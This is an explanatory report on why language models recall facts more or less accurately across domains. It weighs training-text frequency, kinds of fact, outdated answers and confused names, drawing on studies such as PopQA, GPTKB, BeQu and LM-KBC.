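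There is strong evidence that models recall facts about a subject more accurately when it appears more often in the training text, at least when someone else chooses the questions. Domains plausibly differ in how often their subjects appear, but researchers have mostly measured this indirectly. Even if both are true, models may not be more accurate in domains that appear more often when they are asked for open lists, because the model then picks which facts to state.

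### Counting the documents behind a fact

Testing the effect of exposure directly requires the training text, which OpenAI doesn't publish. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) therefore used BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two older model families whose training text is public. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

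The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents contained both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of documents.

Counting the documents that contain both names is a crude measure. In a hand check of 300 questions, each paired with one of its documents, only a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question. The count still predicted accuracy better than counting documents that contain one name. For facts whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. So a model may have trained on thousands of pages about a footballer and still not recall his first club, if hardly any of them name the club.

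Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who had answered the same kind of question with the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, the opposite of the models. The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, where the first model had already done badly. This experiment is the strongest evidence that exposure affects accuracy, because the researchers changed the exposure themselves.

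*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. This measure can be used even when a model's training text is secret. The paper's test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata facts covering 16 types of relationship. The strongest model, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On those 4,000 questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, compared with GPT-3's 19%.

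Popularity mattered much more for some kinds of fact than for others. The larger models named a film's director far more reliably if the film was popular, but they were good at naming a subject's country whether or not the subject was popular. This is probably because a subject's name often indicates its country, so a model can guess the country without having learned it.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) finds a similar pattern in GPT-4.1. Niimi had the model list five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its details appear in the training text. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were made up.

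For the real papers, GPT-4.1's version matched the true details more closely as the logarithm of the citation count rose (a correlation of 0.75). Above about 1,200 citations, it reproduced the details almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at the lowest citation counts, but journals and page numbers only at much higher counts.

Niimi also scores each reference from 0 (invented) to 2 (completely correct). The more-cited half of the references averages 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. This comparison is partly circular, because invented references score 0 and also have no citations. The averages fit the totals only if they include the 17 invented references, which presumably all fell in the less-cited half. Without them, that half would average about 1.09.

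### What facts seen only once reveal

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that rare facts put a lower limit on a model's errors, even if its training text contains no mistakes. The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from other people's birthdays.

Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of birthdays. Ten famous people account for eight statements each, and 20 other people account for one each.

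1. The share of statements about people who appear only once is 20%.
2. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this share is also roughly the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source would be about somebody new. A source that keeps producing people who appear only once probably has many more of them.
3. A newly trained model imitates its text, including the mix of familiar and new people. About 20% of the birthdays it writes will therefore belong to people who are not in the text.
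4. For these people the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.
5. About 20% of the birthdays it writes will therefore be wrong.

The model could have memorised the birthdays of all 20 people mentioned once, so its errors need not be about them. They matter because their number indicates how many other people the text leaves out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the argument, describes a program that memorises every fact in its training text but still has an error rate close to the share of facts seen once.

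The exact result for birthday-like facts is a little weaker than the 20% in the example:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 / W − (35 + 6 × ln N) / √N − δ

Here W is the number of wrong answers to each question (at least 364 for birthdays), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text. The formula holds with at least 99% probability. It is useless for 100 statements because the third term is far above 100%. With a million statements, a once-seen share of 20% and δ = 0, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 11.8% = 7.7%. With 100 million statements, it rises to 18%.

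If birthdays of minor athletes are more likely than those of politicians to appear only once, models should make more errors about athletes by this argument. But the floor applies to base models, which have learned from text and had no further training. OpenAI gave all the GPT models in GPTKB and BeQu further training, which can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid errors by answering a fixed set of questions and saying "I don't know" to the rest. They blame the errors that remain after further training largely on tests that give no credit for abstaining. The floor also doesn't apply to facts that a model can work out from a pattern, such as a plant's genus from its scientific name.

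### Whether domains differ in exposure

To show that facts from some domains appear more often in the training text than facts from others, researchers would have to count them. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-4.1, because its training text is secret, so it is only an inference that facts about places and people appear there more often than facts about sports.

Niimi also uses prominence to explain why accuracy differed across the 20 topics in the citation study. GPT-4.1 did best on vision transformers and diffusion models, two techniques for images, and worst on graph transformers and LoRA, a way of adapting a model with little compute. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1's best topics have more highly cited landmark papers.

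With five references per topic, though, chance alone would produce large differences. If GPT-4.1 were equally good at all 20 topics, the highest-scoring topic would still average about 1.4 on the 0-to-2 scale, and the lowest about 0.5. Even if the differences are real, the topics are all within computer science, so the results are weak evidence about places and sports.

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and carbon emissions, on about 200 countries. The error was the difference between the model's number and the true one, divided by the larger of the two, so an answer of 8 million for a country of 10 million people has an error of 0.2. The average error was about 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest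 errors all had high incomes.

Moayeri and colleagues didn't measure how often these numbers appear in training text, and other causes may contribute. For example, one of the statistics, the share of people with access to electricity, is close to 100% in every rich country, so a model can get it right without having seen the figure. This can't be the main cause, because the order of the regions was much the same for each statistic.

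The gap persists in newer models. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions for each of three countries, mostly about population and health statistics. Each model got every question in English and in four Nigerian languages, including Yorùbá. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
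|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on questions about the US and the UK but only 28% or 29% on questions about Nigeria asked in English. When the researchers asked about Nigeria in a Nigerian language but requested the answer in English, average scores changed by less than two points, so the errors came mostly from missing facts rather than difficulty expressing them.

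Afolabi and colleagues test the frequency explanation by comparing the US and the UK. They conclude that online prominence cannot be the cause of the Nigerian gap, because the models did equally well on both countries even though the US is far more present online. This conclusion is too strong, because a country can be far more present online without its fertility rate appearing on many more pages. If US figures appeared three times as often as British ones, BLOOM's rate of ten points per tenfold increase would predict a gap of only five points, which a test with 100 questions could easily miss.

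At the same rate, however, frequency would explain the 30-point gap only if British and American figures appeared about a thousand times as often as Nigerian ones. They may, or accuracy may rise more steeply with exposure in newer models. The choice of sources may also matter, because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, and a model that hasn't learned that report will miss most of them.

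Afolabi and colleagues also tested their best model on all 54 African countries, with 6,689 questions in English. It got 98% right on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. The frequency of individual facts might explain this gap, because far more pages name a country's president than give its vaccination rate. Numbers may also be harder to recall than names. The amount of text about each country can't explain the gap, since all three categories cover the same countries.

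Accuracy for other regions doesn't neatly match the amount of training text. *TiEBe* (2025) tests recall of notable events around the world. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that models did much better on events in the US than on those in France or Brazil. It also cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues, in which an average of less than 0.2% of training data came from South America.

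But in *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists, models did best on South America, North America and Europe, and worst on Africa and Asia. South America's high score is hard to reconcile with its small share of the data. The score may be due to chance, because 78% of the questions are about North America, leaving few for each of the other continents. Much of the text about South America may also come from other continents.

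GPT-4.1's output suggests that its training text covered some nationalities more than others. In GPTKB version 1.5, a knowledge base built from that output, about 1% of the nationalities are Chinese and 3.6% are Indian, although China and India each have about 18% of the world's population. These percentages show which people the model writes about, but not whether it is less accurate about Chinese and Indian people.

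### Obscure subjects without lower accuracy

In GPTKB version 1.5, statements apparently don't get less accurate as the procedure moves from famous subjects to obscure ones, as they should if frequency determined accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues checked about 100 statements from each layer and found no significant decline in the share that were true, even though the share of subjects with a Wikidata entry fell clearly from the early layers to the later ones and averaged 43%. They conclude that GPT-4.1's knowledge extends well into the long tail, the very many subjects with little text about them.

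Samples of this size can fail to show a moderate decline. If accuracy fell steadily over the ten layers, a total drop of 12 points would have about an 80% chance of being statistically significant, and a drop of 5 points only about a 20% chance.

Accuracy did decline in version 1, which comes from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In the first five layers 38% of statements were true, compared with 31% in the whole knowledge base. The share of subjects that the judge could confirm to exist also fell, levelling off at about 70% in layer 10. The share found in Wikidata fell much further, from 78% in the first five layers to just over 20% in the tenth. Hu and colleagues expect that larger models will still invent things, but about more obscure subjects. That would explain why GPT-4.1's accuracy fell less over the same number of layers.

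Giordano and Razniewski tested the effect of popularity more directly in June 2026. They divided BeQu's subjects into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata and drew 200 from each. The judge was Llama 4 Scout, so the scores aren't comparable with BeQu's main results. Each cell gives accuracy, then coverage.

| Statements in Wikidata | Share of BeQu's subjects | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
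|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 62% | 69.0% / 34.0% | 37.4% / 35.4% | 46.4% / 9.2% |
| 20–49 | 33% | 64.2% / 34.0% | 42.8% / 36.8% | 43.0% / 9.2% |
| 50 or more | 5% | 62.2% / 47.2% | 48.0% / 47.2% | 43.4% / 8.6% |

DeepSeek was 10.6 points more accurate on the most popular subjects than on the least popular, a difference too large to be chance. GPT-5.4 was 6.8 points less accurate on the most popular subjects, only just more than chance could easily produce. Llama's accuracy barely differed between the two groups.

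The reference documents may make models look worse on popular subjects. Twenty web pages can contain most of what is online about a village but only a small part of what is online about Paris, so the judge will leave more true statements about Paris unconfirmed. Without this effect, GPT-5.4's decline might be smaller or disappear, and DeepSeek's improvement might be larger.

The experiment also leaves out the most obscure subjects. Every subject in BeQu has a Wikipedia article and at least ten statements in Wikidata, whereas most subjects in GPTKB version 1.5 have no Wikidata entry that the researchers could find.

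These results are weaker evidence against the frequency explanation than they seem, because distance from the seed is a poor measure of rarity. It depends on which names happen to be linked. Everett, a suburb of Boston, is one hop from Vannevar Bush because he was born there, while Kyoto is three hops away. A missing Wikidata entry is a better sign of rarity, though the program can also fail to find an existing entry because GPT-4.1 wrote the name differently.

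GPTKB prompts the model for shorter lists about obscure subjects. Suppose GPT-4.1 writes 60 statements about Paris and eight about a village, and 75% of each list is true. Its accuracy is the same for both, but it has given 45 true facts about Paris and only six about the village. If a user asked it 60 questions about the village, its accuracy would probably be much lower. In BeQu, GPT-5.4's coverage was highest for the most popular subjects but its accuracy was not, which fits this explanation.

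This defence keeps the link between exposure and recall, but it weakens frequency as an explanation of why accuracy differs between domains. If a model can stay accurate on obscure subjects by making fewer claims, it can do the same in domains with little training text. Frequency would then mainly affect how much the model covers in each domain, and accuracy would depend on how well it limits its output to facts it can recall. DeepSeek does this badly, as its long lists about invented subjects show, and its accuracy rises with a subject's popularity.

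### Comparing domains at equal frequency

Frequency can produce a gap between domains even if a model is equally good at both. In this invented example, accuracy depends only on how many training documents contain a fact:

| Documents containing the fact | Accuracy in both domains | Share of facts about places | Share of facts about sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 85% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 to 1,000 | 70% | 35% | 35% |
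| Under 10 | 50% | 15% | 40% |

Overall accuracy is 74.5% for places and 65.8% for sports. This gap of nearly nine points is about as large as the one Ghosh and colleagues found for GPT-4.1, but it exists only because a larger share of the sports facts are rare. Within each row, accuracy is the same for places and sports.

Researchers could run this comparison on a real model with public training text:

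1. Draw facts from each domain and match them by type.
2. Count the training documents that contain both the subject and the object of each fact, and sort the facts into groups by this count.
3. Ask the model for every fact, so that it can't choose the easy ones.
4. Compare the domains within each group.

If the gap between sports and places disappears within each frequency group, frequency explains it. If the model still does worse on sports, the cause must be something else, such as facts that change or names that are easy to confuse. Detecting an eight-point gap takes about 470 facts per domain in each group, or about 2,800 in total for two domains and three groups.

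Kandpal and colleagues released data on which names appear in which documents for five large text collections. The counts in different collections agree closely, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so they should also give a fair idea of which names are common or rare in the unpublished training text of GPT models.

BeQu's data would allow a rougher comparison, because every subject in its ten domains has a Wikidata entry. Wikipedia page views would be a better measure of popularity than the number of Wikidata statements, which isn't comparable across domains. A footballer's entry may list a dozen clubs, so an obscure footballer could have 20 statements, as many as a fairly well-known plant. But page views, like statement counts, measure how popular the subject is, not how often the fact appears.

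Some results suggest that accuracy would still differ even if frequency were equal. In PopQA, models were good at naming the country of even unpopular subjects, but not the director of unpopular films. Niimi reports that GPT-4.1 learned the titles of papers early but hardly learned their publication years. A reference to a paper nearly always gives both, so frequency can't easily explain the difference. Part of it may arise because some papers appear online one year and in a journal or conference volume the next, so the training text contains two years for the same paper.

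## Numbers, changing facts and confused names

A paper's title and its publication year are different kinds of fact, and a model may recall one kind more accurately than the other. Accuracy could therefore differ between two domains just because they contain different kinds of fact. Ghosh and colleagues explain GPT-4.1's low scores on business and sports this way, calling the knowledge in these domains "more numeric and time-sensitive".

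An invented example shows the logic. Suppose a model gets 85% of names and 60% of numbers right in every domain:

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers | 30% | 65% |
| Accuracy on names | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy on numbers | 60% | 60% |
| Calculation | 0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 60% | 0.35 × 85% + 0.65 × 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 77.5% | 68.75% |

The model's accuracy on each type of fact is the same in both domains, but its overall scores differ by 8.75 points because the domains have different shares of numbers. The gap is the difference in those shares (0.35) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between names and numbers (25 points).

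GPT-4.1 scored 8.2 points lower on sports than on locations, though chance could explain this. Because scores for names and numbers differ by 25 points, the share of numbers would have to be about 33 points higher in sports than in locations to explain the gap. Ghosh and colleagues don't report these shares. About four in ten objects in GPTKB version 1.5 are plain values or phrases, but the predicates that most often have such objects are website and occupation, which aren't numeric. The 2.7 million dates that Ghosh and colleagues could identify make up less than 3% of all statements. A 33-point difference therefore looks large, although sports and business may contain many numbers other than dates.

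### Some numbers are much harder than others

LM-KBC is a yearly competition in which teams receive a subject and a predicate and use a language model to list every correct object. The latest edition, held at the AKBC workshop (AKBC, 2026), allowed only open models with up to 32 billion parameters and prohibited web search and further training. A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value.

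*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The system took third place, according to the programme of AKBC's *11th Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction* (2026). *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) used Mistral Small 24B. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports results by predicate for five systems from the previous edition, all of which had to use the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The table gives F1, which for the two numeric predicates is the share of correct answers.

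| Predicate | Answer | Khalil and Mourad | Bui and colleagues | Winner of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a land border | names | 95.8% | 95% | 89.0% |
| Stock exchange of a company | names | 87.2% | 73% | 54.3% |
| Area of a place | number | 82.0% | 77% | 32.0% |
| City where a person died | name | 57.0% | 53% | 56.0% |
| Winners of an award | names | 33.8% | 37% | 8.3% |
| Capacity of a venue | number | 31.6% | 23% | 9.0% |

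Both 2026 systems scored at least 50 points higher on areas than on capacities. With about 100 subjects for each predicate, chance can't explain that gap. Both systems also scored higher on areas than on cities of death, which are names rather than numbers.

Part of that last difference comes from the scoring. About 40% of the people in the death questions are still alive, so the correct answer for them is an empty list. Khalil and Mourad's figures imply that their system named a city for roughly 33 of the 100 people and was right about 23 of them, an accuracy of about 70%. It returned nothing for about as many people who had died, and these omissions are the main reason its F1 is low. Awards are also a special case because the test has only ten, some with hundreds of winners.

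Capacities are hard to recall partly because a stadium can have more than one. The figure can change after a renovation or depend on whether standing room is counted, whereas a lake's area hardly changes. AKBC uses the highest published figure, so a model can recall a genuine capacity and still be marked wrong. Bui and colleagues also report that their model often confused a venue with a larger one of the same or a similar name in the same city.

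The category "number" is therefore too broad to explain much about accuracy. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tests models on the atomic numbers of elements, river lengths, university enrolments and social media follower counts. An atomic number never changes and has fewer than 120 possible values, whereas a follower count can change within minutes.

The ranking of predicates by accuracy also varies between models. In 2025 the winning system scored 24 points lower on areas than on cities of death, but in 2026 Khalil and Mourad scored 25 points higher on areas. They used a larger model, and AKBC corrected the units of some areas in May 2026. If the 2025 data contained the same unit errors, some correct areas were counted as wrong.

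The prompt can also change which kind of fact a model recalls more accurately. On the competition's practice data, Bui and colleagues found that the model scored 98% on borders and 82% on areas when it reasoned step by step. With direct questions, it scored 27% on borders and 55% on areas, so it was more accurate on numbers than on names. They attribute the difference mainly to the reasoning and only partly to badly formatted answers.

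Further training can make numbers harder to recall. Khalil and Mourad used the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has learned only to continue text. Google's chat version, with a prompting procedure designed for it, scored 20 points lower on areas and 16 lower on capacities, but only one lower on borders. In a separate trial with identically worded prompts, the base version gave the correct area at least once among several answers for 95 of 100 places, and the chat version did so for 69. The drop was much smaller for the older Gemma 2 27B, from 82 to 77, so the effect depends on how a developer trains the model. All the GPT models in GPTKB and BeQu have had further training, which could explain some of their trouble with numbers.

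### Dates, quantities and easy guesses

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports wrong answers on 37% to 47% of questions about founding years but on less than 1% of those about capitals. Its explanation is that a model can guess any plausible four-digit number. This comparison makes years look harder than they are, because capitals are among the most repeated facts, while the questions about years covered universities, museums, bridges, sports clubs and similar things. Even so, questions about the names of such things were generally easier than questions about when they were founded.

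*FactNet* (2026) compared four kinds of fact, using the same number of questions for each. GPT-4o answered 34.2% of the English date questions with a wrong date. Relations between things, such as who married whom, were also error-prone, but quantities were less so. By this test, it would be wrong to expect more errors in a domain full of quantities than in one full of names.

Some facts are easy to get right because they have few possible answers. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three models gave the right gender for public figures more than 99.9% of the time. A model can usually guess a gender from the first name, but it can't guess a birth date. One model in BeQu's test correctly gave 11 May as the birthday of the Russian ice hockey player Mikhail Pashnin, but gave the year as 1986 instead of 1989.

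The ranking also depends on how strictly a study compares answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0% on the voice types of singers in one test, but 45.3% when a program restricted its answers to accepted wordings, according to *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025). The model had evidently stored many of the voice types but phrased them differently. For numbers, a study has to choose how close an answer must be. An answer that overstates a company's revenue by 7% would be wrong under LM-KBC's 5% rule but right under a 10% rule.

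### Company revenues and sports results

The largest test of recalled business figures uses such a 10% rule. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) asked models about 197,000 questions on the revenues of 17,621 US-listed companies from 1980 to 2022. Llama 3 70B was right about 2017 revenue for 54.17% of companies and about 1995 revenue for 6.32%.

A company's revenue for a past year doesn't change, apart from the occasional correction, so outdated figures can't explain the low scores. The scores are good evidence that such numbers are hard to recall in themselves. But accuracy was more than eight times as high for 2017 revenues as for 1995 revenues, and the kind of fact can't explain that gap because it is the same in both years. A more likely reason is the amount of text about each year. US companies' filings have been online since about 1995, and far more pages discuss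 recent results.

Company size had a similar effect. When a company's market value was ten times as high, the odds that Llama 3 70B gave its revenue correctly were 2.7 times as high. The odds of a wrong figure were also 1.2 times as high, because the model declined to answer less often. Measured accuracy on business must therefore depend heavily on which companies are in the sample, and a model that recalls the revenues of large companies well could look unreliable if the sample contains many small ones.

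There is no comparable test of recalled sports statistics. *Moneyball with LLMs* (2025) had models fill in tables of cricket scores from written match commentary, so they didn't need to recall anything. GPT-4.1 was still about 12 points less accurate on batsmen's scores for matches in 2025, after its training had ended, than for earlier ones. It may have seen the older commentaries or results during training and been helped by memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about three points more accurate on the newer matches, so they weren't harder for every model. GPT-4.1's drop is at most indirect evidence about recall.

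Models can also get sports questions wrong when the answer is a name. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the questions that the very small Qwen3-1.7B got wrong asked for players and teams, such as the winner of baseball's World Series in 2009. Such names are difficult for a different reason than numbers, because the same competition has a different winner almost every year and the texts about each final are similar.

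The most common kinds of error in BeQu are also mostly non-numeric. Among the statements that their documents contradicted, Giordano and Razniewski found that the most frequent predicates gave a subject's class and location, followed by birth and death dates, then country, nationality and birthplace, and then the directors and actors of films. Dates are the only numeric predicates they name.

However, these are counts, not error rates. Class and location are also the most common predicates in GPTKB version 1.5, so they could produce the most errors even if each statement were fairly reliable. Numbers may also be missing because the judge tends to label a figure neutral when its passages don't give one. The results by domain are a little more informative. For two of the three models in BeQu's domain test, the documents contradicted statements about works of art most often, and statements about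 films and books consist largely of names.

### When a correct fact goes out of date

A model can recall a fact exactly as it learned it and still be judged wrong because the fact has since changed. OpenAI gives GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff as 1 June 2024, but the judge for GPTKB version 1.5 searched the web in 2025. The statement (United Kingdom, primeMinister, Rishi Sunak) was true on the cutoff date, but Keir Starmer took office five weeks later. A judge reading current pages would call the statement false, but might call it true if the search returned an old page.

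Some facts were probably out of date even at the cutoff. Ghosh and colleagues counted the years mentioned in GPT-4.1's statements and found that the counts peak at 2020 and fall steeply around the cutoff. Only 232 statements give a death date in 2024, with fewer than 20 for each month from June on. Shah and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with revenues. All four of the models they tested most fully did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. They leave the cause open, but a likely one is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so a model's training text covers the last years before the cutoff less fully than text collected later would.

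To estimate how many subjects could be affected, Giordano and Razniewski sorted 100 random BeQu subjects by how likely the knowledge about them is to change:

| Knowledge about the subject | Share of subjects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| will never change | 46% | historical events, dead people, chemical compounds |
| is unlikely to change | 29% | small towns, established institutions, retired public figures |
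| is likely to change, possibly soon | 25% | young and active public figures |
| will certainly change, possibly soon | 0% | none |

Far fewer than 25% of statements could go out of date. An active footballer may change clubs next summer, but their birthplace, birth date and former clubs will stay the same. Suppose a fifth of the statements about changeable subjects describe a current state, and a fifth of those go out of date between a model's cutoff and the judge's search. Outdated facts would then make up 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1% of all statements.

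Changing facts could still matter within a domain. If 60% of the subjects in sports were changeable and 40% of the statements about them described a current state, the same calculation would give 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4.8%, more than half the gap between locations and sports. All of these shares except the 25% are invented, but they show how change over time could have little effect on a model's overall accuracy and still lower its score in one domain.

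Whether a person is alive is a simple example of a fact that can change. The three models in *When the Text Is Silent* got this right for 95% to 97% of public figures, a few points below their accuracy on gender. Deaths after the models' training probably explain some of the difference, although a model can also be wrong about a death that happened long before it was trained.

Outdated facts should affect politics at least as much as business, yet politics ranked third of the seven domains for GPT-4.1. Its sample was probably too small for that ranking to be good evidence. The statement that William McKinley currently represents an Ohio district also isn't a typical outdated fact, because he died in 1901.

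Researchers could easily test this directly by checking whether the business and sports statements that the judge called false were true on 1 June 2024. If time is the main cause, many of the verdicts should change to true, and more of them than in the other domains. Putting a date in the question is a partial remedy. Khalil and Mourad asked whether each person was alive as of 1 July 2026, which makes the correct answer clear, but a model still can't recall a death that happened after its training.

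### Answers that belong to something else

Of the 50 statements that Ghosh and colleagues couldn't verify as correct, 32 had a wrong object, mostly taken from a related thing, nine had a doubtful subject and nine had a garbled predicate. About a quarter of all statements in version 1.5 were not judged true. If the sample is typical of these, wrong objects lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points, or between 12 and 19 allowing for sampling error. Outdated facts probably explain far less, though some may be among the 32, since a former prime minister named as the current one is also a wrong object taken from a related thing. A sample of 50 is too small to compare domains.

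Wrong answers often come from confusing the subject with something better known. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 statements about family relationships that switched from a fictional character to a real person or the other way round. For example, the musical *Hamilton* has a character called Alexander Hamilton whose wife is Eliza Hamilton. When the procedure reached her name, GPT-4.1 described the historical person instead of the character. Version 1.5 of the procedure gives the model only the name, and the model picks the better-known person or character who has it.

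*Speak, Memory* (2023) measured a similar effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models had to supply a character's name that had been blanked out of a passage from a novel. In their wrong answers for a set of other books, names from novels they had memorised appeared about 1.35 times as often as names from an equally large set of novels they had not memorised. The effect is moderate, but it shows the models putting familiar names into texts where they don't belong.

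Models probably confuse similar names because they give the answer with the strongest overall association, and similar names share some of their associations. Suppose the training text links a small club's stadium to its capacity of 8,000 in 20 documents and links a national stadium in the same city to 60,000 in 2,000 documents. If 5% of the second association carries over to the small stadium, 60,000 has the weight of 100 documents against 20 for the correct figure, and the model answers 60,000. Language models don't literally count documents, but the example shows how a weak resemblance to something famous can outweigh the correct fact. This mechanism would also explain the venue errors that Bui and colleagues found.

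Names can mislead a model in the same way even when it isn't confusing two particular things. One model in BeQu's test said the Belgian photographer Marie-Françoise Plissart was French, a reasonable guess from her name. *When the Text Is Silent* reports that models reliably recognise a public figure from a slightly misspelled name. This helps when the user makes a typo, but it could cause mistakes if the spelling is correct and the name belongs to somebody less famous.

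A mix-up can also make several statements wrong at once. GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but BeQu's documents contradict both claims. The two errors are consistent with each other, because Goff headed the school of architecture in Norman. Asking the model again may not reveal such errors. Khalil and Mourad found that Gemma sometimes gave the same city of death in most of its answers about a person who was still alive, so they had to add a separate question about whether the person had died.

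Sometimes a model has learned the right association but can recall it in only one direction. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages in which GPT-4.1 had named one person's spouse, then asked it who that spouse had married. It named the right person in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and gave a wrong answer in 78%. These facts aren't numeric, and a past marriage doesn't go out of date.

Confusion between similar names could affect some domains more than others. Sports has reserve teams, youth teams and a new edition of each competition every season, and business has parent companies and subsidiaries with nearly the same name. Species names are designed to be unique, which may be another reason for the high accuracy on animals and plants in BeQu. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, PRISM, has separate questions for confused identities (735), conflicting memories (1,230) and recent facts (275).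 A benchmark that separated these categories within each domain could show whether models mix up more names in sports and business.

### Why places do well despite their numbers

Locations had the highest accuracy of the seven domains, even though an entry on a town can include many numbers, such as its population, area, elevation, postcode and coordinates. This counts against the idea that numbers explain the lower accuracy in other domains.

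Models do badly on many figures about places, although the LM-KBC results suggest that such numbers are easier to recall than others. In those results, models were far more accurate on areas than on the capacities of venues. But in Afolabi and colleagues' test, which used different questions, the best model got only 26% of statistics about African countries right.

A better reply is that GPT-4.1's own output determines which facts are scored. The predicates locatedIn and country together have about 4 million statements in version 1.5, and both are easy to get right for most towns. If GPT-4.1 mostly lists such facts, locations can score well even if it recalls populations poorly. Accuracy could then still depend on the kind of fact, but this explains the differences between domains only if sports and business have a larger share of numbers that are hard to recall, and nobody has published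 that share.

Researchers could settle the matter by sampling statements by predicate within each domain. They would sort the predicates into names and numbers, and each of these into facts that change and facts that don't. A company's founder is a stable name and its chief executive a changing one, while its founding year is a stable number and its revenue a changing one. They would then draw the same number of statements from each group in every domain. These are two possible results, again invented and simplified to names and numbers:

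| | Places | Business |
|---|---|---|
| **If only the mix of facts differs** | | |
| Accuracy on names | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy on numbers | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy with equal shares of both | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| **If the domain matters as well** | | |
| Accuracy on names | 85% | 78% |
| Accuracy on numbers | 60% | 52% |
| Accuracy with equal shares of both | 72.5% | 65% |

If both domains have equal shares of names and numbers, the gap disappears in the first case and remains in the second. Detecting an eight-point gap when accuracy is around 60% requires about 600 statements per group, so comparing two domains with four groups each would require about 4,800 statements.

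The cleanest comparison would use kinds of fact that several domains share, such as the founding year of cities, companies and football clubs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* comes closest to this, with 557 questions about universities, journals, museums, bridges, sports clubs and places. Some domains were still easier than others among things of similar prominence, measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover them. Models did much better on the names of journals than their prominence would predict, though there were only 39 of these questions. The paper attributes such differences to how often people mention each type of fact online. A journal's name appears in every reference to one of its articles, but its founding year hardly ever does. If that is right, some kinds of fact are harder to recall because people seldom write them down, so the kind of fact and its frequency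 in the training text are partly the same explanation.
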